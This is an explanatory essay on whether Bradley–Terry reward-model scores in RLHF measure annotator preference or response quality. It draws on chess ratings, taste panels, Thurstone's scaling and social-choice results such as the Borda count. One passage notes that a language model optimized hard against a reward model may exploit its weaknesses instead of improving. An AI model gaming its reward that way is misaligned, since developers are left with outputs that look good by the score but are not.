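# Does the Bradley–Terry Score in Reward Modeling Measure Preference or Quality?

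## How a reward model learns a score from comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that helped turn text-predicting language models into assistants such as ChatGPT. The scores come from comparisons in which people see two responses to the same prompt and pick one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts many such picks into numbers. Researchers agree on how this conversion works but disagree, often without noticing, about whether the score describes what people like, estimates how good a response is, or is just the output of a particular procedure.

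### From choices to numbers

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model until it can follow a user's questions. They then collect human choices between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that about 40 contractors did the labeling for OpenAI's InstructGPT models, and that the reward model's training set covered some 33,000 prompts. A contractor ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the developers broke each ranking into all the pairs it implied, so nine responses yielded 36 comparisons.

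*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, includes a comparison from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One response is just the name Jacob Zuma. The other response gives Cyril Ramaphosa as the president as of the model's last update, and adds that political positions can change and that the user should check a current source. The annotator, the person comparing the responses, preferred the longer one. The reward model receives the prompt, the two responses and which one was preferred, but not the annotator's reason.

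To build the reward model, engineers take an existing language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and attach a small "head" in its place. The head condenses the network's internal representation of the prompt and response (4,096 numbers in the case of the model LLaMA 7B) into one number. Before training, that number is arbitrary. Training ties it to the choices through the Bradley–Terry formula:

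P(y₁ chosen over y₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two responses, and σ, the sigmoid function, turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50 per cent. For every comparison in the dataset, training then tries to reduce the log loss:

loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores far above the rejected one, and it grows when the order is wrong. Minimizing the average loss over the dataset means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood.

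Suppose 100 annotators compare the same two responses and 70 of them choose y₁. Write d for the difference r₁ − r₂. The average loss is −0.7 ln σ(d) − 0.3 ln(1 − σ(d)), and its slope with respect to d is σ(d) − 0.7. The loss is therefore lowest when σ(d) = 0.7, which gives d = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A 90 per cent choice rate would give 2.20. The difference in scores is thus the logarithm of the odds that one response is chosen over the other. If all 100 annotators chose y₁, the loss would keep falling as d grew, and only the rest of the data and the limits of training would keep d finite.

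In practice the reward model can do without the hundred votes. Because it computes each score from the text, a pair that one annotator judged once still affects the scores of many similar responses. It also makes predictions about pairs that nobody compared. If y₁ beats y₂ 70 per cent of the time and y₂ beats y₃ at the same rate, the differences add up to 1.69, and the formula gives y₁ an 84 per cent chance against y₃. No annotator reported that figure. It follows from the decision to give each response exactly one number. (What a predicted 70 per cent is a probability *of* is a further matter, on which the formula leaves several options open.)

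### A score without a zero

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant c to both leaves the prediction unchanged: (r₁ + c) − (r₂ + c) = r₁ − r₂. Scores of 0.85 and 0 fit the example above exactly as well as 100.85 and 100, or −3 and −3.85. The scale of the scores does matter, because doubling every score would raise the predicted 70 per cent to 84 and fit the data worse.

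The constant added to the scores can also differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, proves that adding any function of the prompt to the scores leaves every choice probability unchanged. The comparisons therefore don't show that a poem with a score of 2 is better than a tax answer with a score of 1. How those two scores relate depends on how the network happened to generalize.

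Developers set the zero point by convention. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI project on summaries of Reddit posts, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. The InstructGPT developers did the same with their contractors' demonstrations. Zero then marks the average of some human texts, not the line between acceptable and unacceptable. Ten poor answers to a prompt and ten excellent ones can receive the same ten scores if annotators choose between answers at the same rates within each set and never compare answers across the sets.

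The lack of a fixed zero in the scores does no harm in the last step of RLHF. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt does not change which language model comes out best. Optimizing too hard for the scores does cause trouble, because the language model may exploit weaknesses of the reward model rather than improve, as Liu and colleagues warn. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point. Lambert attributes the problem to the reward signal being "at best a proxy objective".

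### Three readings of the number

If the score is a proxy, the obvious candidates for what it stands for are preference and quality, and "quality" can mean more than one thing.

A preference here is what someone would choose when offered the options. Quality can mean at least three things. The first is factual correctness, which the answer "Jacob Zuma" lacks. The second is conformity to a stated standard. For example, Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries of fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and judged them by how faithfully they conveyed the post to someone who could read only the summary. The third is goodness all things considered. Lambert imagines a user who panics about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, while a warmer one sympathizes and suggests a single run-through before resting. Neither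 reply contains an obvious error and no stated standard covers the case, but one may well be better for this user.

A response can be good in one of these senses and bad in another. A summary can be faithful to a post that is full of falsehoods, and a correct answer can be useless to the person who asked. People can also prefer a response that is worse in any of these senses. In the PRISM example, the annotator may have wanted the right name, liked a full sentence better than two words, or found the note of caution reassuring, but the reward model gets the same label in all three cases.

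Three readings of the score are then possible:

- On the *preference reading*, the score describes what annotators would choose.
- On the *quality reading*, the score estimates how good a response is by an external standard (a correct answer, a written policy, the user's interests) which the annotators' choices can miss.
- On the *procedural reading*, the score has no meaning beyond the labeling and fitting procedure that produced it, so that a different interface or a different pool of annotators would simply have produced a different number.

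The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't determine whether the score measures preference or quality, because it places no condition on where the labels come from. Lambert discusses reward models trained on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one incorrect, with the correct one labeled "chosen". Such a model is still a Bradley–Terry model with the same loss, but its labels encode correctness rather than anyone's preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember their users, uses labels that are close to pure preference. Its 87 participants compared answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories and marked the answer they would prefer to receive.

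### One number, several names

Papers on reward modeling typically give the same score several names, such as quality, utility and preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* says that the score "represents response quality through a learned utility", and its next sentence is about modeling "pairwise preferences". Liu and colleagues posit an unobserved reward "measuring the quality of the response", call it a latent utility in the next sentence, and propose to infer it from preference feedback. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) says that reward models infer an overall "goodness" from preference data, and that a higher score means the raters behind the data are more likely to prefer the response. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) first say that the score indicates how well a response "aligns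 with human preferences" and then fit it to approximate a "ground-truth reward function".

Papers that use the same loss also describe the score differently. Stiennon and colleagues write that the reward model predicts the log odds that a summary "is the better one, as judged by our labelers". *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* follows their method but describes the log odds that a labeler will *prefer* one response. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) leaves the labeler out of the description and says that reward models assess the quality of outputs, as evaluation metrics do.

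"Utility" is probably the most misleading of these words, because it can suggest general usefulness when the mathematics ties it to a chooser. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), each annotator has their own utility for each response and chooses by that utility plus a random disturbance. The reward model then learns one function from the annotators' pooled choices, and where annotators differ, that function may not match the utility of any of them.

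Whether the score is called preference or quality often makes no difference. When one response is plainly better and annotators can see that it is, ranking the responses by the annotators' choices gives the same order as ranking them by quality. But the distinction mattered in a case Stiennon and colleagues dealt with. In an earlier project on training language models from human feedback, labelers rated the resulting summaries highly, while the researchers thought they were fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training their labelers to agree with the researchers, and reached 77 per cent agreement on a subset of the comparisons (the researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time). That remedy makes sense if the earlier labelers had fallen short of a standard. If the score is only supposed to describe what labelers prefer, they had made no mistake, and the researchers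 were replacing one set of preferences with another.

### Whom to ask, what to ask, and how to check

The choice of reading therefore affects how one collects the data. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, works out many of these effects by asking what role annotators play. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community believes or prefers. Or they may represent the public and hold a kind of authority, so that their decisions bind the designers whether or not they are correct. These roles match the three readings only loosely. Extension and evidence about facts mostly belong with the quality reading, because the annotator can be wrong in both. Evidence about a community's preferences belongs with the preference reading. Authority more or less belongs there too, although Coyne's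 point about it concerns who has the right to decide, not what a score measures.

Someone who wants evidence about facts should hire people with the relevant expertise and ask, in Coyne's example, "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" Someone who wants a community's preferences should recruit a representative sample, whose members need no special qualifications, and might ask whether most people would find an output offensive. A designer who wants a policy applied should pick annotators who judge as the designer would and ask them which response best fits the policy. The designer can then grade these annotators against labels the designer wrote, but grading people this way in a survey of preferences would remove those whose preferences the survey is meant to find.

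The natural test of a trained reward model depends on whether its score is taken to measure preference or quality. A measure of preference should predict new choices by the same kind of people who made the training comparisons, while a measure of quality should rank responses correctly where the right order is known. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) objects that existing benchmarks rely mostly on general criteria such as correctness and helpfulness, although reward models stand in for preferences that vary between users.

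The procedural reading calls for a different check, which is to have people repeat their comparisons. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did so three days later, they favored the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68 per cent. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some annotations express no preference at all. They found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on the content's harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

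## What the score meant in sport, psychophysics and consumer choice

Statisticians and psychologists were turning pairwise choices into numbers long before anyone scored chatbot answers, and they had several names for the result. Newman (2023), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, lists playing strength, worth, skill and merit as names for the same parameter. The names come from fields that compared things as different as chess players, weights, crimes and pork.

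### Chess players and pork roasts

The formula's first known use was in chess. In *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, Zermelo (1929) set out to estimate the strength of players when some of them had met more often than others. He gave each player a positive strength u and set the probability that player A beats player B at u_A / (u_A + u_B). If each player's score is the logarithm of their strength, this becomes the sigmoid formula that reward models use. Glickman writes in *Introductory note to 1928* (the title uses a different date for Zermelo's paper) that the statisticians who took up the model in the 1950s may not have known of Zermelo's work. Glickman also traces Arpad Elo's chess rating system, which the World Chess Federation still uses, to Zermelo's model.

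The example in Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's 1952 paper came from a tasting, as Bradley (1982) recounts in *Paired Comparisons*. Two tasters compared pork roasts from hogs on three different diets, and each taster judged every pair of diets five times. Bradley adds that his interest in the subject began with tests of taste and smell, where no natural measuring scale is available. Papers on reward modeling, however, tend to credit the sporting use to Bradley and Terry. For example, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give the ranking of sports teams as the 1952 paper's original objective.

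One of the two tasters chose the roast from the first diet in only one of its ten comparisons, while the other chose it in seven. The first diet was the second taster's favorite, but it came last in the pooled data, with 8 wins out of 20. Bradley attributed the large differences in the data to the tasters' disagreement. So the paper that gave the model its name already contained a case in which the pooled score described neither taster's preferences.

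### Deriving the formula from noisy utilities

Zermelo simply asserted his formula. One way to derive it is from a random utility model, in which a person chooses the option whose value plus a random term is highest. Let the two responses have values r₁ and r₂, and let the person act on

U₁ = r₁ + ε₁ and U₂ = r₂ + ε₂

where ε₁ and ε₂ are independent random terms with the same Gumbel distribution. This is a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, which statisticians often use for the largest of many random values. The probability that a Gumbel term falls below some number t is exp(−e^(−t)), and its density at t is e^(−t) exp(−e^(−t)).

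Write d for r₁ − r₂ and suppose for the moment that ε₁ has the value t. The person then chooses y₁ if ε₂ is smaller than t + d, which happens with probability exp(−e^(−t−d)). Averaging over all the values that ε₁ could take gives

P(y₁ chosen) = ∫ exp(−e^(−t−d)) · e^(−t) exp(−e^(−t)) dt

The substitution s = e^(−t) turns this into a simple integral from 0 to infinity:

P(y₁ chosen) = ∫ exp(−s(1 + e^(−d))) ds = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) = σ(d)

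That is the Bradley–Terry formula, and its derivation shows that the unit of the score is the spread of the random term. If the spread were half as large, the same gap in value would produce twice the difference in scores. A big difference can therefore mean that one response is far more valuable or that people choose between the two with little randomness.

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula without a random term, from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. Block and Marschak showed in 1960 that a random utility model can always reproduce probabilities that obey this axiom. In *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, Bradley (1953) wrote that a particular bell-shaped distribution of noise is sufficient to produce his own model but did not appear to be necessary.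 A good fit between the formula and a set of choices is therefore weak evidence about how people made those choices.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a version with normal (Gaussian) noise in 1927. In the general form that Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, gives it, the formula reads

P(1 chosen over 2) = Φ((S₁ − S₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂))

where S₁ and S₂ are the scores, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much the impression of each item fluctuates, and ρ is the correlation between the two fluctuations. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, this formula allows an ambiguous item to have more noise than a clear one, so a given difference in scores need not always produce the same choice rate. Thurstone's simplest case, which he called Case V, assumes equal fluctuations, and it behaves almost exactly like the Bradley–Terry model in the middle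 of the range. In the earlier example with two win rates of 70 per cent, Case V (with no correlation between the fluctuations) gives y₁ an 85 per cent chance against y₃ instead of 84.

The two versions differ more on lopsided pairs. If both rates are 99 per cent, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that y₃ will beat y₁ about once in 10,000 comparisons, and Case V predicts about once in 600,000. Chess provided some evidence on this point. Elo first assumed normal distributions, but weaker players won more often than his model predicted. The modern system uses the logistic curve instead, as Plus' *Deciding who's top* explains.

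### What varies from one comparison to the next

In chess, the random term represents day-to-day variation in a player's performance. The rating estimates the player's average performance and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

Thurstone attributed the variation to perception. Someone who compares the same two handwriting samples on different days may judge them differently because the impression each sample makes fluctuates. A sample's score is the impression it makes most often. Strictly, this theory describes one observer repeating the comparison many times, but Thurstone also applied it to groups in which each person judges a pair once. He thought this reasonable for something like handwriting as long as the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular elements of a sample. Bradley and Terry's two tasters seem to be split in this way.

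Economists who study consumer choice instead attribute the variation to differences in individual taste that the analyst can't observe. In 1974, Daniel McFadden divided the value of an option into a part that reflects the representative tastes of a population and a part that reflects the individual's own. The analyst sees only which option each person took, so a commuter's choice of the bus can look random even if that commuter takes it every day without wavering.

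Sun and colleagues use a similar setup for reward models. Each response has one fixed utility, each annotator adds a personal term to it, and the annotator then picks the response with the higher total. All the randomness comes from which annotator received the pair. Mathematically this is very close to McFadden's model, but Sun and colleagues call the shared part an "oracle" utility and the personal part a bias. The recorded choices are the same under either description, but an annotator who likes shorter answers than most people do has misjudged a true value in Sun and colleagues' terms and has a different taste in McFadden's.

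Repeated judgments can distinguish one person's inconsistency from disagreement between people. Because each pork taster judged every pair five times, Bradley and Terry could see that one taster nearly always rejected a roast that the other usually chose. If each taster had judged each pair only once, it would have been much harder to tell whether the tasters disagreed or were just inconsistent.

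### Results, weights and crimes

The rules of chess decide who won a game, whatever the players think of each other, but they don't fully settle what makes a player strong. *Landau on Chess Tournaments* (2022) describes an early debate in chess journals over whether a player's total score reflected the player's quality. Some players did well against strong opponents and badly against weak ones, while others did the reverse and ended with the same number of points.

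Zermelo proved that when everyone plays everyone else equally often, his model's strengths rank the players in the same order as their total scores. Two players with equal totals therefore get equal strengths, and beating the champion earns no extra credit. A chess player could object that this leaves out something about quality and point to the moves, which a strong computer program can now grade. Even though the results are beyond dispute, converting them into a single strength depends on the model.

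Weight can be measured physically, so an experimenter can ask someone which of two cylinders is heavier and then check the answer on a scale. Weber's law, one of the oldest findings of psychophysics (the study of how sensations relate to physical quantities), depends on such a check, because it concerns the ratio between two magnitudes that people *correctly* tell apart in, say, 75 per cent of attempts. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone contrasts it with his own law, which doesn't use the physical magnitudes and so has no criterion of correctness. The proportions in his law are "merely proportions of similar judgments". This allowed him to extend the method to things that have no measurable physical magnitude.

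In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, Thurstone used paired comparisons to measure how serious people considered different crimes. He gave 266 University of Chicago students all 171 pairs of 19 offenses and told them to underline the more serious offense in each pair, guessing if necessary. About 75 per cent judged forgery more serious than bootlegging. He computed a scale from such percentages, setting vagrancy, which the students judged least serious, at zero. The scale reproduced the choices fairly well. For example, it predicted that 83 per cent would judge seduction more serious than forgery, and 82 per cent did.

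Thurstone wrote that his scale gave the seriousness of offenses "as judged", and that the group's judgments might be quite wrong by some objective standard. This is close to the preference reading of a reward model's score, except that the students were judging how serious the offenses were, not reporting what they liked. A student could sensibly think the rest of the group was wrong, but the method couldn't show who was right.

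The scale could also rank two offenses in the opposite order from the one most students chose. When the students compared homicide directly with rape, 56 per cent called homicide more serious, yet rape scored higher on the scale because of how the two offenses compared with the other seventeen. Thurstone allowed that unreliable data might explain the reversal. Still, a model that gives each item one number is fitted to all the comparisons together, so its ranking of two items can contradict a narrow majority.

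### Tests of liking and tests of attributes

Food scientists had a practical reason to separate what people like from what they perceive. A company may want to know whether customers will enjoy a new recipe, or whether a cheaper ingredient has changed the taste. Bradley's 1953 paper distinguishes four kinds of tasting panel:

| Purpose of the panel | Who sits on it | What the panel provides |
|---|---|---|
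| Detecting differences | Preferably three to ten good judges, usually trained | Judgments that each judge can repeat |
| Quality control | A small, experienced and long-standing panel | A check that the product keeps to its standard |
| Consumer preference | Many untrained people who represent the market | Which product they prefer |
| Quality evaluation | A very small number of official graders | An absolute taste score, usually as part of a composite grade |

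A judge who can't tell two samples apart is useless on a panel that looks for differences. Laboratories therefore tested candidates by giving them three samples, two of them identical, and asking which was the odd one out. The experimenter knew the answer, and a candidate who guessed would be right a third of the time. Consumer panels have no equivalent test. Shoppers with dull palates also buy products, so removing them would make the panel less representative of the market.

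The Bradley–Terry model can describe judgments of both liking and perception. In his 1982 account, Bradley says that panel members may report which sample they prefer or which is sweeter, smoother or whiter, and that he will "loosely refer to preference judgments" in all these cases. Agresti (1992) introduces such models with both kinds of judgment: wine-tasters say which chardonnay is preferable, and fashion designers say which fabric is softer. So when a statistician writes that one item was "preferred", the word may only mean that someone picked it. Some of the confusion over reward models probably comes from this loose usage.

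Quality evaluation was the hardest of the four tasks. An official grade combined several measurements, and somebody had to decide how much weight to give each. Bradley considered estimating the weights statistically, but that would have required reliable grades that did not already depend on the existing weights. He couldn't see where such grades would come from and thought any practical attempt would be somewhat circular.

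### Essays and legal work

Teachers face the same circularity when they mark essays. Thurstone already mentioned scales for handwriting and English composition, and examiners today use comparative judgment, in which they choose the better of two pieces of work and a statistical model turns the choices into scores. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites Pollitt (2012), among other sources, for the argument in favor of the method. Experienced judges can recognize qualities such as nuance or persuasive force that are hard to list in advance, so a direct comparison may capture what a fixed marking scheme would miss.

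Yang and colleagues stress that high agreement among judges, which supporters of the method can cite, doesn't establish validity. Judges may agree because they rely on the same surface cues, which have little to do with quality. If every examiner favored the longer essay, they would agree perfectly, but the scores would measure length.

Researchers have looked for an outside standard against which to check the scores. In mathematics education, they have compared the scores with conventional examination marks, which shows whether the two methods agree but leaves open what the marks themselves measure. Scores for legal briefs could be checked against who won the case, but winning is an unreliable sign of a good brief. A strong brief can lose because the facts are bad, and a weak one can win because the law clearly favors its side. Chess ratings don't have this problem, because they predict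 who will win, and winning is what the players are trying to do.

Yang and colleagues therefore created the quality differences themselves. For each of 30 legal tasks, they prompted a language model to produce work at three levels of quality, and practicing attorneys then compared the results in pairs. The attorneys' choices matched the intended order in only about 67 per cent of single comparisons, but the rankings from many comparisons matched it closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect match). This is good evidence that attorneys' choices can track a real difference in quality despite a lot of noise, but weaker evidence about ordinary cases, where nobody has arranged the difference beforehand. The standard also rested partly on expert judgment, because an attorney with more than 30 years of experience decided whether the differences were realistic.

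### Where response labeling fits

Chess is the poorest match for reward modeling, despite the frequent talk of players and matches. It is a better match for Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote between the answers of two language models. Sun and colleagues report 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons there. A language model writes a fresh answer each time, so its performance can vary as a chess player's does. A reward model scores a single finished text, which doesn't change between comparisons, so any variation has to come from the judges or the circumstances in which they judge. In both settings, a person picks the winner, rather than the rules of a game. Labels are closer to chess results when a fixed rule decides the winner, as with pairs of correct and incorrect solutions.

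Factual claims in a response are more like weights. Annotators may misjudge them, but someone can check them, by looking up who the South African president is, for example, just as an experimenter can put a cylinder on a scale. Asking which of two responses is more harmful resembles Thurstone's question about crimes, since there is usually no instrument to settle the answer. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* marked the answer they would prefer to receive, much as members of a consumer panel pick the product they prefer.

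Asking trained labelers which response is better overall most closely resembles marking essays. The labelers are meant to recognize quality, but much of the evidence that they do is agreement, as it was for Stiennon and colleagues' labelers. That evidence is open to the same doubt as agreement among examiners. If the researchers and the labelers shared a bias toward confident prose, training the labelers to agree would have preserved it.

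Reward modeling also lacks some of the checks that the older fields had. Bradley could test whether the model fitted his data because tasters had compared the same few products many times. In one experiment with four versions of a product and 372 comparisons, the predicted and observed choices differed by no more than chance would explain. When the model failed to fit, he often found that one product had a characteristic the others lacked, which swayed choices whenever that product was in the pair. But Sun and colleagues point out that each response in a typical reward-modeling dataset appears in only one comparison. Developers can test predictions on new pairs, but they can't tell from a single choice whether another annotator would have disagreed or the same one would have changed their mind.

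Many pairs of responses also combine several of these cases. The two answers about the South African president differ on a fact that anyone can check, and in length and caution, which are partly matters of taste. The PRISM annotator made one choice that covered both kinds of difference. A food laboratory would have separated them, giving the factual question to a few judges who had proved accurate on such questions and the question of preference to a large sample of the product's intended users.

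## The view that the score describes what annotators prefer

The simplest argument for the preference reading is that a reward model learns only from recorded choices. If 90 of 100 annotators choose "Jacob Zuma" over the correct answer to a question about who is South Africa's president, the loss is lowest when the Zuma answer scores 2.20 higher. The same would be true if Zuma were still in office, because no term in the loss refers to the facts, a written policy or the user's interests.

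The reward model inherits information from the underlying language model, perhaps including who the president is, but training makes the score depend on that information only as far as it helps to predict choices. Scores will rise with correctness if annotators tend to pick correct answers, and with confidence if they tend to pick confident ones. Correctness therefore affects the score only as a predictor of choices, just as length does.

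The records leave out the annotators' reasons, so the strongest version of the view is a claim only about their choices. It also depends on annotators having fairly settled preferences to report, which is open to doubt.

A harder problem is whose preference the score describes when annotators differ. The pooled score in Bradley and Terry's pork tasting already matched neither taster's preferences.

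### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity, the day of the week, the criterion the annotator applied, and passing errors of judgment.

In their model, response a has utility u(a, z), where z stands for the hidden context. The annotator picks whichever response has the higher utility given z. The reward model never sees z, so all it can learn from the data is

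p(a, b) = the share of contexts in which u(a, z) is greater than u(b, z)

with ties counting as half. Thurstone's theory of fluctuating impressions is a special case, in which z is a fresh set of random errors for each comparison. The same formula thus covers one person who wavers and two people who firmly disagree.

### The Borda count

The main theorem in *Distributional Preference Learning* is that the fitted scores rank the responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of wins against the others. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random from a fixed set of responses, and a score for each response that can take any value.

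The proof is short. For a single pair with a 70 per cent choice rate, the slope of the loss was σ(d) − 0.7. With many responses, the slope with respect to one response's score r_a is, up to a constant, the sum of such terms over all its opponents b. At the minimum this sum is zero, so

Σ σ(r_a − r_b) = Σ p(a, b)

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for response a if a meets each opponent once, and the right side is the number a gets on average. The fitted scores therefore reproduce every response's average share of wins. Counting each response as tying with itself adds half a win to both sides. The left side is then the same increasing function of the score for every response, so a response with more wins must have a higher score.

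*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this equation back to Zermelo. He and several later authors assumed that the results follow the Bradley–Terry model, but the theorem holds for any pattern of disagreement, including patterns that the model fits badly.

Suppose 60 annotators rank three responses A over B over C, and another 40 rank them B over C over A. A beats B by 60 to 40, and beats C by the same margin. B beats C in every comparison. The average shares of wins are:

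- A: (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6
- B: (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7
- C: (0.4 + 0.0) / 2 = 0.2

The reward model puts B first, although most annotators prefer A to B. Solving the equations gives B a score about 0.31 above A's, with C about 1.24 below A. These scores get every pair wrong:

| Pair | Annotators who choose the first response | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
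| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

Yet each response's average predicted share is exactly right. A's predicted shares of 42 per cent against B and 78 per cent against C average 60, as its real shares do. No three scores could match all the pairs, because if A usually beats B and B always beats C, the model implies that A beats C nearly always. Minimizing the loss spreads the error across the pairs, so the model predicts that B usually beats A, even though a narrow majority preferred A.

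If C is removed, A leads B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. None of the annotators has changed their mind about A and B.

### Which responses are in the pool

Developers rarely draw pairs uniformly from a fixed list. Halpern and colleagues give a more general version of the theorem, in which both responses are drawn independently from any single distribution, and a response's Borda count becomes its chance of beating another response drawn from that distribution. In the example, B leads only if C makes up more than a fifth of the responses drawn. If the pool holds three paraphrases each of A and B and one copy of C, C's share is a seventh, so A comes first.

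This worry is realistic because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Procaccia and colleagues that adding a near-copy can substantially change the scores of other responses. As a remedy, Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses with many close neighbors, which requires deciding what counts as close. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, see no obvious way to extend the link with the Borda count to pairs whose responses are not drawn independently.

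The rule also gives annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If just over 20 of the 60 people who favor A pretended to prefer C to B, B would win less than 80 per cent of its comparisons with C, B's average would fall below 0.6, and A would come first. A contractor paid per label probably has little reason to misreport, but someone with a stake in how a chatbot answers political questions might.

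The theorem also assumes that each score can be set freely, but in a real reward model one network computes all the scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Ge and colleagues about models that multiply fixed features of a response by learned weights. When every annotator prefers one response to another, such a model can still give the preferred response the lower score, whereas no ordinary voting rule would overturn a unanimous vote. This can happen because the same weights have to fit all the comparisons, and fitting most of them well can put the unanimous pair in the wrong order. The proof constructs cases where this happens but doesn't establish how common they are.

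### Mild majorities and strong minorities

Choices show which response someone prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The information matters a great deal to the few who need the grant.

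Suppose 80 per cent of the users value a response without the information at 1 and one with it at 0, while the other 20 per cent value the response without it at 0 and the one with it at 10. The average value is 0.8 without the information and 2 with it. But users choose the response without it 80 per cent of the time, so its score is higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.

Collecting more comparisons would not help. If the low-income students valued the information at 2 instead of 10, its average value would be 0.4 and leaving it out would be better on average, but the choices would still split 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, however many it receives.

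*Distributional Preference Learning* gives a second example, which shows that the score can go wrong even when the majority is right. Response a has a value of 10 for 60 per cent of people and 0 for the rest, b has a value of 3 for 90 per cent and 1 for the rest, and c has a value of 2 for everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and on every pair most people choose the response with the higher average. Yet b gets the highest score, because it wins 65 per cent of its comparisons on average and a wins 60 per cent.

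Rewriting the Borda count as an average of percentages explains these results. Each person's utility for a response is replaced by the percentage of responses that this person values less than it, and those percentages are averaged over people. Someone who adores a response and someone who barely prefers it to the others therefore contribute the same amount to its score if both rank it first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also checked the prediction with simulated choices between numbers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, a number's utility was the number itself. From 0.8 upward, it was either double the number or zero, with equal chances. Average utility therefore rises steadily from 0 to 1. The Borda count drops by about half at 0.8, because a number in the upper range loses nearly every comparison in which its utility is zero. The scores from ordinary Bradley–Terry training closely followed the Borda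 count.

The fitted scores do rank responses by average utility if each response's departures from its average are independent and follow the same distribution, provided that distribution isn't too odd. This is roughly the case when hidden context amounts to random error. The Pell Grant case doesn't meet this condition, because the departures are tied to a particular kind of content and a particular kind of reader.

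A supporter of the preference reading can accept all of this, because on that view the score describes choices. Average utility is a separate quantity, and calculating it requires putting different people's satisfaction on a common scale. It also isn't clear that giving more weight to intense preferences would be an improvement. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. But the examples do show that the score doesn't measure how well a response serves people on average.

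### How much satisfaction the choices can cost

Gölz and colleagues measure the gap between choices and average utility with a quantity called *distortion*:

distortion = (best achievable average utility) / (average utility that the method achieves)

They take the worst case over all possible populations of users, assuming unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 would mean that users lose nothing, and a distortion of 2 would mean that they might get only half the satisfaction possible.

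The users in this analysis choose less consistently than those in the Pell Grant example. Each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, choosing x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). The parameter β sets how closely choices follow utilities. If a user would pick their least favorite response over their favorite 1% of the time, β is about 4.6. The data now contain some information about the intensity of preferences, because people with strong preferences choose more consistently than people with weak ones.

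This trace of preference strength is distorted, however, because the sigmoid function flattens as the difference in utility grows. With β at 4.6, a difference of 1 raises the choice rate from 50 to 99 per cent, a gain of 49 points, while a difference of 0.1 raises it by 11 points. A preference one tenth as strong thus has nearly a quarter of the effect, and a large group with mild preferences can cancel out a smaller group with strong ones.

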